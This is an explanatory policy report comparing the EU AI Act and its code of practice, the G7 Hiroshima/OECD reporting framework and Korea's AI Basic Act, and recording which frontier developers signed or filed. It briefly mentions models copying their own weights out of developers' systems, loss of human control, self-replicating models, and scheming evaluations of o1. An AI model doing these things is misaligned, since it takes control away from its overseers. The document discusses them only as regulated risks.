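# Which frontier AI developers accepted the EU code of practice, Hiroshima reporting and Korea's frontier duties

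## What the EU, Hiroshima and Korean regimes ask of a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Since 2023, governments have set up three regimes for the risks of these models. The European Union has a law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show that they follow it. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has a voluntary code of conduct from its Hiroshima AI Process, and companies can publish reports on how they apply it. South Korea has its own law, the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026.

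Under each regime, a developer should assess what harm its models could do, act to prevent it and inform someone outside the company. The penalty for doing none of this ranges from nothing to a fine in the billions. The EU regime is the easiest to misread because it includes both a binding law and an optional code.

### The AI Act applies with or without a signature

The AI Act covers, among other things, general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. To identify them, the European Commission, the EU's executive, looks first at how much computation went into training, a rough measure of a model's scale. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. According to a Commission Q&A, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.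 The "provider" is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is headquartered. Selling access over the internet counts as putting the model on the market. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before doing so.

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties for every provider. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the regulator on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) public are exempt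 from the first two duties.

That exemption does not apply to the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the first threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, it can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones despite its training compute, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

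Providers of these systemic-risk models have four further duties. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a reprint of the law by a nonprofit, obliges them to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models;
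- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

On the third duty, the European Commission (2025) explained in its guidelines that serious incidents include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

These duties apply whether or not a company signs anything. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as systemic-risk models. Far more capable successors have since replaced them. Any company with a current frontier model on the European market can expect to owe all eight duties.

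### What signing the EU code changes

Articles 53 and 55 don't specify how much testing is enough or what an adequate copyright policy looks like. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code, from here on) fills in these details. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. On 1 August, the Commission issued an opinion that the code meets the requirements of both articles, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

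The code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form that providers can use to document their models, and the Copyright chapter sets out how to write and apply the copyright policy. Both chapters are for complying with Article 53 and are relevant to any provider. The Safety and Security chapter is for complying with Article 55 and is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models. It is also by far the most demanding, with ten of the twelve commitments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

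A company that signs the safety chapter starts by writing a framework that describes how it will find, measure and reduce systemic risks and what level of risk it will accept. For each model, it then identifies the risks, which must always include loss of human control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it writes scenarios, runs evaluations, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the estimate with the risk tiers in its framework. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model with its reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

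According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. A developer that sends its notice on 1 March and plans to launch on 1 April must therefore confirm its framework by 18 March.

The chapter has weaknesses. Each company sets its own level of acceptable risk, though it must do so in advance so that it cannot change the level just before a launch. Signatories need not meet the chapter's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to deal with systemic risk, so the public learns little. CSET's researchers criticised the limited publication but judged the chapter as a whole more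 rigorous than what developers were doing at the time. The experts who led the drafting had assumed that the duties would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that the 10^25 threshold could soon take in hundreds of models.

Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that signs an approved code can rely on it to show that it complies with the law until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Commission staff will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission also promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other companies. It takes code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

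The code's own objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory that follows the code could still, in principle, lose a case. The Act gives a "presumption of conformity" only to companies that comply with harmonised standards. CSET overstated the code's main benefit by describing it as this presumption, meaning that regulators would take adherence as proof of compliance.

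A company that does not sign the code must show compliance by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means", meaning any other method that satisfies the Commission. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code, so even a company that rejects the code may end up measuring itself against it. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do.

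Partial signing is possible. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for the duties which that chapter covers and falls back on alternative means there, as xAI did for transparency and copyright. In a separate set of answers on signing, the European Commission added that there is no deadline and that a signatory may withdraw at any time. Legally, then, a signature is easy to give and easy to take back. (The guidelines and answers are the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts; only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the law means.)

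### The EU dates and powers

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It told signatories that it would treat them as acting in good faith if they could not carry out every commitment at once, a benefit of signing that has now expired.

Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while later models got no grace period. Since developers replace their leading models within months, the extension covers less of the frontier with each release. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, a different category. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the amendment did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement.

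The European Commission can now demand information, demand access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market, and impose fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including the weights and source code, and to require the company to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding, before it has opened proceedings for a fine.

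For now, the AI Office prefers to use its formal powers only when talks with providers fail. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", meetings with providers about their risk practices, as the office's first tool.

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD questionnaire

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from October 2023, is older than the EU code and much looser. Its eleven actions include testing models for risks before and after release, publishing reports on capabilities and limitations, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights, developing ways to mark AI-generated content, and funding safety research. Its list of risks overlaps with the EU's, with weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking near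 the top, and adds the danger of models that copy themselves or train other models. The G7 describes the document as "voluntary guidance", uses "should" in almost every sentence, and leaves each country free to take its own approach.

The G7 governments promised to develop a means of monitoring. The job went to the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which launched a reporting framework in February 2025. The OECD (2025) invited developers to file first reports by 15 April 2025 or at any time afterwards, and to update them yearly. According to Brookings, an American think tank, the original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on topics such as how a company identifies and evaluates risks.

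Companies write their own answers for the Hiroshima reports and attest that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD publishes each report in full. Its staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true, as Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) explains.

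The effort is also modest, at roughly three to four hours according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The revised version that the OECD (2026) launched in May 2026 relies heavily on tick-boxes and is open to smaller firms and to companies that merely use AI systems, so a filing under it is less specific to frontier developers than one from 2025. No regulator enforces the framework, and a company that doesn't file just goes without a listing under the Hiroshima brand.

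### South Korea's frontier duties

Korea's AI Basic Act is binding law, like the EU's, and it reaches foreign companies whose systems affect people in Korea. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the Act's obligations into three tracks: transparency for generative AI, broader governance duties for AI in sensitive fields such as health care or hiring, and safety requirements for frontier models. The safety requirements are in Article 32.

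Korea's frontier duties under Article 32 apply only to a system that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, uses state-of-the-art technology, and has the potential for a broad impact on fundamental rights, in the wording of *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters from the US government's International Trade Administration. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. Crossing the EU threshold is enough to trigger the presumption, which the company must then rebut, while crossing Korea's meets only the first of the three tests. A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train would therefore exceed the EU threshold but have no duties under Article 32.

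A developer whose system qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks across the system's life, run a risk management process, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act.

A separate duty, in Article 36, catches more companies. A foreign AI business without an address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative, a person or entity there that answers to the ministry on its behalf, if it meets any one of these thresholds:

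- total revenue of KRW 1 trillion (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of KRW 10 billion (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

A company may also have to appoint a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend a service or correct a fault. The revenue thresholds are low for this industry and don't depend on compute, so a developer can need a representative even if Article 32 covers none of its models.

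Enforcement has barely begun because MSIT announced a grace period of at least one year from January 2026, during which it will generally hold off on investigations and fines. It made an exception for cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations.

### What a breach can cost

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $200 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum is $6 billion. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. The Commission may impose a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, withheld information or supplied false information, ignored a measure the Commission had requested, or refused access for an evaluation. The same maximum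 applies to all four grounds.

Korea's maximum fine is KRW 30 million. The law firm Cooley converts that to about $21,000, but it is just under $20,000 at the exchange rate used for the dollar figures above. The fine equals roughly three seconds of turnover for the company in the example, compared with eleven days for the EU maximum. The Hiroshima Process has no fines.

Cooley lists three grounds for fines under the Korean law: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. The list does not include breaches of the frontier duties in Article 32. On that reading, a developer that never assessed its model's risks would face a fine only after disobeying an MSIT order to correct the failure. The ministry's stronger sanction is its power to order the suspension of a service that threatens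 safety, which could cost a company its Korean revenue for as long as the order lasted.

All of these figures are maximums. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company may respond less to a large maximum fine that nobody expects a regulator to impose than to a small cost it is certain to bear.

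For that reason the size of the fine is a poor measure of a regime's *bite*, meaning how far the regime makes a developer do what it would not otherwise do, or face consequences for refusing. Measuring the first part requires comparing what the company did with what it would have done anyway. A developer that already had a safety framework and tested its models for dangerous capabilities before July 2025 had to change less after signing the EU code than one that had done neither. The second part includes fines, delayed launches, lost markets, extra demands from regulators and reputational damage. Publishing a report could lead a company to change its practices, so even a regime without penalties could have some bite. If signatories changed nothing, a regime with a $6 billion ceiling on fines could have very little.

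Companies accept each regime in a different way. In the EU, a company signs all or part of the code. One that declines is still bound by the AI Act but gives up one way of proving that it complies. Under the Hiroshima Process, a company must file a report, and a pledge to file one is not enough. Korea has no code to sign, so a developer accepts its regime by obeying it. The developer must submit its results to MSIT if a model meets all three tests, and appoint a representative if the company crosses one of the thresholds. It can do both without telling the public.

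## Who filed reports under the Hiroshima Process, from 2025

Acceptance is easiest to check under the Hiroshima Process because the OECD publishes every report on its website with the organisation's name and a date.

The G7 began the process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023 and promised in the Trento Declaration of March 2024 to monitor the code of conduct. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), the OECD's task was to monitor the code's use by organisations "choosing to implement it". The framework would therefore show what volunteers did, and the OECD was not asked to look into companies that ignored the code.

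The OECD tested a draft questionnaire in the summer of 2024, took comments from companies, academics and civil society groups, and launched the framework on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies had committed to filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Salesforce) and seven Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). The OECD's target date was 15 April 2025. Amazon's report is dated 31 October, and the other twelve companies' reports are dated 23 April or earlier. The OECD published the first 19 reports in early May.

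### Who is in the register

The OECD's register held 60 reports on 30 November 2026: 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The table shows where the leading developers stood on that day. The page counts come from Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by researchers at Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

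| Developer | 2025 report | Pages | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 April | 30 | 2 October |
| Anthropic | 15 April | 10 | 2 October |
| Microsoft | 15 April | 60 | 2 October |
| Google | 18 April | 28 | 2 October (almost certainly) |
| Amazon | 31 October | 23 | None, though it pledged one |
| Mistral AI | None | – | None, though it pledged one |
| Meta | None | – | None |
| xAI | None | – | None |
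| Chinese developers | None | – | None (not eligible) |
| Korean model developers | None | – | None |

The 2025 dates seem to be the days on which companies filed, since many fall weeks before the OECD released any reports. In 2026 the OECD gave all 31 reports submitted between June and September the same date, 2 October. Google's second report is inferred from a 30 November copy of the register, in which one American entry has no company name. The entry for Google's 2025 report is also missing the name.

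OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are clearly frontier developers. Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify, because they train their own large models but earn much of their AI revenue by selling access to other companies' models. If all five count, frontier developers filed a fifth of the 2025 reports and about a ninth of the 2026 reports.

Japanese companies were the largest group in 2025, with nine reports. These came from the telecoms operators NTT, KDDI and SoftBank; the electronics and computing groups Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi; the online retailer Rakuten; and the AI companies Preferred Networks and ABEJA. Salesforce, the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and its subsidiary TELUS Digital, the Danish video software maker Milestone and the Indian IT company Infosys also filed. So did AI21 of Israel, which builds language models, but well behind the frontier.

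The other filers were small. Three had fewer than ten employees, and one of them, MGOIT of Romania, filed the earliest report in the register, dated 15 February 2025. Fayston Preparatory School in Korea has filed twice.

Growth in 2026 came almost entirely from organisations that don't build frontier models. The OECD launched the simpler 2026 questionnaire in Paris, under France's G7 presidency. France had no entries in 2025 and ten in 2026, including the Paris transport operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt and the legal research company Jus Mundi. Cohere of Canada was the only newcomer known mainly for training its own large models. Judging the framework by its total of 60 would therefore overstate its success with its original target, the developers of the most advanced systems.

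### Who is missing

Meta, which also refused the EU code, and xAI, which signed one chapter of it, have never filed a Hiroshima report. Neither was among the thirteen companies that made commitments in February 2025, or on the list of more than 50 that the OECD (2026) published when it launched the new version of the reporting framework in May 2026. Both are American companies and could file at any time.

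Mistral AI, the leading French developer, was on the May 2026 list but had not filed by the end of November. Only about 20 of the organisations on that list had a 2026 report in the register six months later, so a company's announcement that it will report is weak evidence that it has done so. Anthropic was not on the list but filed a report. The OECD's next analysis will draw on reports submitted by 15 January 2027, so organisations that have not yet filed can still be included.

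DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu could not file reports from China even if they wanted to. The OECD accepts reports only from organisations based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body now attached to the OECD) or a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China is none of these. Their absence is therefore not evidence of whether they are willing to report, but it leaves a large gap because Chinese companies make the strongest models with publicly available weights.

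South Korea is an OECD member, so its companies are eligible. None of its main model developers (Naver, LG, SK Telecom, Samsung, Upstage) has filed. The only Korean organisations in the register are the school and By My Side Labs, which filed in November 2026.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote

For frontier models, the most important questions in a filing are how a company decides that a risk is too high, whether outsiders test its models, and what it does with information about incidents.

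OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question on risk thresholds by summarizing the company's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High" capability in any risk category the company tracks, and before it further develops a model that reaches "Critical". These requirements are concrete, but the answer does not explain what a model must be able to do to count as High, or how OpenAI judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Readers must consult the framework for those details. The rest of the answer lists eight kinds of risk, from help with biological attacks to unclear responsibilities between business partners, and much of it could apply to any large software company.

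OpenAI was more specific about outside testing. Before releasing GPT-4o, it wrote, it worked with more than 100 external red teamers, or adversarial testers, who between them spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. Some had access for several months to versions of the model at different stages of training. OpenAI said its models had also been tested by the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes and two independent labs, METR and Apollo. For its o1 model, it said, Apollo tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and METR tested how well the model could work autonomously and do AI research. Outsiders can check all of this against the labs' own publications. But OpenAI did not promise outside testing for its next model or explain whether a bad result would stop a release, and it undertook to publish testers' findings only "where possible and relevant".

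The companies' answers about incidents are the least detailed. When the OECD asked whether they use incident reports, including those from other organisations, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each answered with just "yes", though Google added some explanation in a comments box. OpenAI then listed the ways outsiders can report problems to it: a disclosure policy for security flaws, a feedback form for odd model behaviour, and a bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws. Anthropic's and Google's reports, both titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), describe in almost the same words an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. Anthropic gave no example of an incident it had shared and no criteria for deciding which ones to share.

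Google's answers are fluent and cautious. It summarised its Frontier Safety Framework, under which it runs "early warning" tests to catch a model before it reaches a "Critical Capability Level", the point at which Google thinks the risk of severe harm rises, but it did not say where those levels lie. It explained that external groups, including a government body, had designed their own tests of Gemini 1.5, and that some testers worked full-time while others gave a day or two a week. It named none of them. The same answer is more specific about a fund for independent safety research, which Google helped to create with an initial $10 million.

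Nearly every answer in Anthropic's ten-page report instead consists of one or two sentences referring the reader to a section of its Transparency Hub, a part of its website. Anthropic answered directly on only a few points, such as its legal form as a public benefit corporation and the training that every new employee gets on its safety policy. On the hub, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* covers its monitoring of models after release, its channels for reporting vulnerabilities and its certification under an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic can edit the hub at any time, so a reader who follows the links today may not find what the company was relying on in April 2025. The hub was also not written for the OECD, and one passage is labelled as serving four separate pledges, including the Hiroshima code.

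All three reports were also soon out of date. OpenAI drew its examples from GPT-4o and o1, Google from Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The OECD published the companies' next reports almost 18 months later, and by then each company had replaced those models several times. The EU code's safety chapter ties reports to model releases, but Hiroshima reports follow the calendar, so a company could release a much more dangerous model the day after filing without having to tell the OECD.

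### What the OECD and independent researchers found

The OECD's September 2025 working paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 reports. (OECD staff later wrote in *Inside AI risk management* that the paper analysed all 25 reports from 2025, but five of those are dated October or later.) In the press release, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and were evaluating risk in increasingly sophisticated ways, including adversarial testing and tools that use AI. In a summary of its ten main findings, it added that companies' ways of identifying risk were as varied as the risks they worried about, and that the reports suggested a cultural shift towards voluntary openness.

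These conclusions go further than the evidence supports. The OECD had only the first round of reports, written by the companies themselves. From these it could describe the methods companies claimed to use, but not tell whether they applied those methods or whether the methods were improving.

Bogen and colleagues were more sceptical, although they thought the framework valuable and wanted it to continue. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses from researchers, companies, policymakers and public interest groups, and interviewed some of the people involved. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies usually didn't distinguish practices already in place from those they were planning or piloting. They described safety tests but rarely gave numbers, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge whether the tests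 worked. A third of the reports linked extensively to other documents, and some of these gave a link instead of an answer.

The researchers blamed the questions as well as the companies. Many questions took the form "does your organisation do X?", which invites a yes and a general statement. It was also unclear what a report should cover. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of someone else's system. Two reports may therefore not be directly comparable.

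Bogen and colleagues found that the developers of the large underlying models relied on documents they had already published, such as safety frameworks and system cards (the safety reports that accompany a new model), and remained vague about how these policies work in practice. Smaller organisations, which had less to link to, tended to answer in the report itself. The companies with the most staff and public scrutiny may therefore give the least detail. Anthropic's ten-page report fits this description closely, while OpenAI's thirty-page report fits it only in part.

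The OECD revised the questionnaire partly in response to such complaints. The 2026 version has tick-boxes, which companies supplement with written descriptions, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice. The first results are more precise than the 2025 analysis. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Of those 26, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. The second figure is useful because it shows a gap that companies had no reason to advertise. Still, it is self-reported, and most of the organisations are not frontier developers.

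### Can outsiders hold a company to its report?

Critics complain that nobody checks whether the reports are true and that the frontier developers mostly repeat policies that were already public. The OECD concedes the first point on the register, where it also warns that a listing is not an endorsement. The second complaint is largely right about the three reports above. For example, OpenAI had already committed to its rule for High and Critical models in a document on its website.

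The framework's defenders reply that public reports are useful even if nobody inspects them. *Bridging frameworks*, by two researchers at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, makes this case on the OECD's site. It argues that the Hiroshima reports are public and answer a common set of questions, whereas much of what companies prepare under the EU regime is not public. It finds that 80% of the questions in the 2026 version touch on something the EU's rules also cover, but it rates only 58% of those, a little under half of the whole questionnaire, as strongly or partly aligned with the EU's rules. A company could reuse its EU work on the overlapping questions in a Hiroshima report, which customers, journalists and rivals could read.

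Salesforce, which filed in both years, presented openness as a commercial advantage in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. This holds only if customers can tell a careful company from a careless one, and filers have resisted efforts to make this easier. After the first round, researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 filers, then held a meeting in Tokyo to present a draft system for scoring the reports. They wrote in the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that several participants objected strongly, fearing that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward those that were good at writing reports. Both fears are reasonable for a voluntary scheme. But without some way to rank or at least compare reports, a company loses little by filing a vague one.

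The reply is stronger for claims that an outsider can test. If OpenAI rated a model High and then released it without the safeguards described in its report, critics could quote the report against it and ask the OECD to act. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the OECD may remove a company from its list of participants if the company acts in a way that is "not in line with its submission" or supplied information that it did not believe to be accurate. Somebody outside the OECD would have to find the discrepancy first. As a modest step towards outside checking, Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies state which parts of a report independent auditors have reviewed, who the auditors were and what they found.

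There is no public record of anyone formally challenging a report, or of the OECD removing a company for breaking its commitments. No company is known to have withdrawn a report, and all 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues listed in January 2026 were still in the register in late November.

Most of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 missed the yearly update, and the OECD may delist participants that do so. Sixteen of them (counting Google) filed again in 2026, but 14 of those were late, probably because the OECD was rewriting the questionnaire until the end of May. The other nine had not filed again by 30 November 2026, when their reports were all more than a year old. Amazon is the only one of the nine at or near the frontier; the others include SoftBank, Preferred Networks and AI21.

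## Who signed the whole EU code, and why

The five large developers that filed Hiroshima reports in 2025 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon) also signed all of the EU code. So did Mistral AI, which has promised a Hiroshima report but not filed one. All six had committed by 1 August 2025, when the Commission published its first list of signatories, three weeks after the code. In the preceding weeks, some of them had asked for delays.

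### The letter asking for a pause

At the start of July 2025, companies could still hope that the duties for general-purpose models would not begin on 2 August. The code was due in May but had not appeared. *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (MLex, 2025) reports that the Commission had said in June it was open to pausing the AI Act if compliance tools were not ready in time. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June and that the Czech Republic wanted a pause of at least two years.

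On 3 July the heads of a large group of European companies published an open letter asking the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for general-purpose models, then a month away, and the rules for high-risk AI systems, then due in August 2026. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* put the number of signatories at 46, including some forums and associations. Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Philips, Siemens and Mistral were among them. Kroet (2025) reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* that they wanted time for companies to implement the rules and for the EU to simplify them. They also argued that a delay would persuade investors that Europe took its competitiveness seriously.

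Most of the companies named in the press are airlines or make aircraft, chip-making machines or medical equipment, so the high-risk rules probably worried them more. Mistral, the only leading model developer among them, was asking to delay duties that would apply to it within weeks.

Google and several other companies made the smaller request of a grace period to implement the code. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that the AI Board, which represents EU member states, was discussing when companies should implement the code, and that the end of 2025 was one possibility.

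The Commission refused to pause the Act, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which was the other half of the letter's request.

### What the Commission offered instead

When the code came out on 10 July, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, invited every provider to sign and promised "a clear, collaborative route to compliance". A week later, the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) added that the Commission would name the signatories publicly on 1 August. The Commission asked, but did not require, companies with models already on the market to sign by that date, which some press reports described as a deadline.

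The AI Office partly met Google's request by promising good faith towards signatories that needed time, for example to put the code's cybersecurity measures in place. The Commission did not say how long this would last, and a company that refused to sign would also have a year without fines, though not the AI Office's goodwill. *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, from NEMO, a network of European museum organisations, is therefore too generous in calling the promise a one-year grace period.

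Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, argued that the code was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, so signing would add to a company's burden. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that de Champris thought the final text had streamlined the safety measures but made the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs worse. De Champris's argument is strongest on copyright, where the code adds detail to a short legal duty. It is weaker for the regime as a whole, because companies that don't sign take on other burdens.

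Several members of the European Parliament had the opposite complaint. In a letter that Andrews describes, they alleged that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed some public transparency and weakened the provisions on assessing and reducing risk. They wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on the changes. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that the companies had won important concessions and had "no excuse not to uphold the Code". If the legislators were right, the concessions developers won during drafting partly explain their decisions in July.

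### The order in which the six committed

| Developer | Public commitment | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | By 11 July 2025 | Had asked for a two-year pause |
| OpenAI | 11 July | The AI Board had to approve the text as it stood |
| Anthropic | 21 July | Rules must stay flexible |
| Google | 30 July | Copyright, slower approvals, trade secrets |
| Microsoft | 31 July | The AI Act needs simplifying |
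| Amazon | On the first list, 1 August | None on record |

MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reported that Mistral was the first leading company to commit to the code and OpenAI the second. Mistral's reasons for signing are harder to find than its objections to the timetable, but signing was compatible with those objections. The letter asked the Commission to delay the law. After the Commission declined, Mistral still needed a way to comply, and the code was the simplest.

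OpenAI has since described itself as the first US company to sign. The order of announcements supports this, though the Commission's list does not show when each company submitted its form.

### What the developers said

In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature depend on the AI Board formally approving "the current version", which protected the company if governments reopened the text. The rest of the statement is largely a business plan. OpenAI described EU countries as among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers, and launched a European version of its programme for working with governments. It offered to help build data centres, bring ChatGPT into schools and raise money for start-ups. It also complained that regulation too often gets the attention in Europe, and asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for small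 European firms.

OpenAI presented the code's safety practices as ones it already followed. It wrote that signing "reinforces" measures it had pioneered, and listed its Preparedness Framework (first published in 2023 and updated in April 2025), system cards, published evaluation results and network of outside testers.

Anthropic made a similar claim but gave more reasons for wanting the code itself. It had already argued that the industry needs baseline transparency rules that hold companies to account for how they identify, assess and reduce risks, and it thought the code provided them. It said the safety frameworks the code requires would "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models are. It singled out the assessment of catastrophic risks, particularly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

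Anthropic's one reservation was about flexibility. It said it had revised its own policy several times in under two years, most recently to clarify which attackers one of its security standards should cover, and that the industry was still working out how to assess the systemic risks named in the code. It therefore wanted the AI Office to keep adapting the code, with help from groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. This is a reasonable technical point, but it is also convenient for the companies, since the Forum's members are the developers the code is supposed to constrain.

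Google had the most objections. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first drafts had, but warned that the Act and the code could still slow AI in Europe. It was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets, but gave no examples.

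The copyright objection is the easiest to connect to the code's text. Andrews reports that signatories promise not to get around paywalls and similar technical barriers, and to keep their web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) away from sites known for pirated material. A developer could argue that these commitments go beyond what EU law requires. It is less clear which approvals Google had in mind. Signatories must send the AI Office their safety documents before a release, but neither the Act nor the code requires them to wait for its permission. As for trade secrets, those documents go mainly to the regulator, which can also demand information from companies that haven't signed.

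Refusing to sign would therefore have done little to address Google's concerns about approvals or trade secrets, because any such problems come largely from the Act. Google could have avoided the copyright commitments by leaving out that chapter, as xAI did, but MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) noted that it signed in full. Google's reservations had no legal effect, but with them it gave notice that it would argue about how the AI Office applied the code. It promised to be "an active voice" for an approach that favours innovation.

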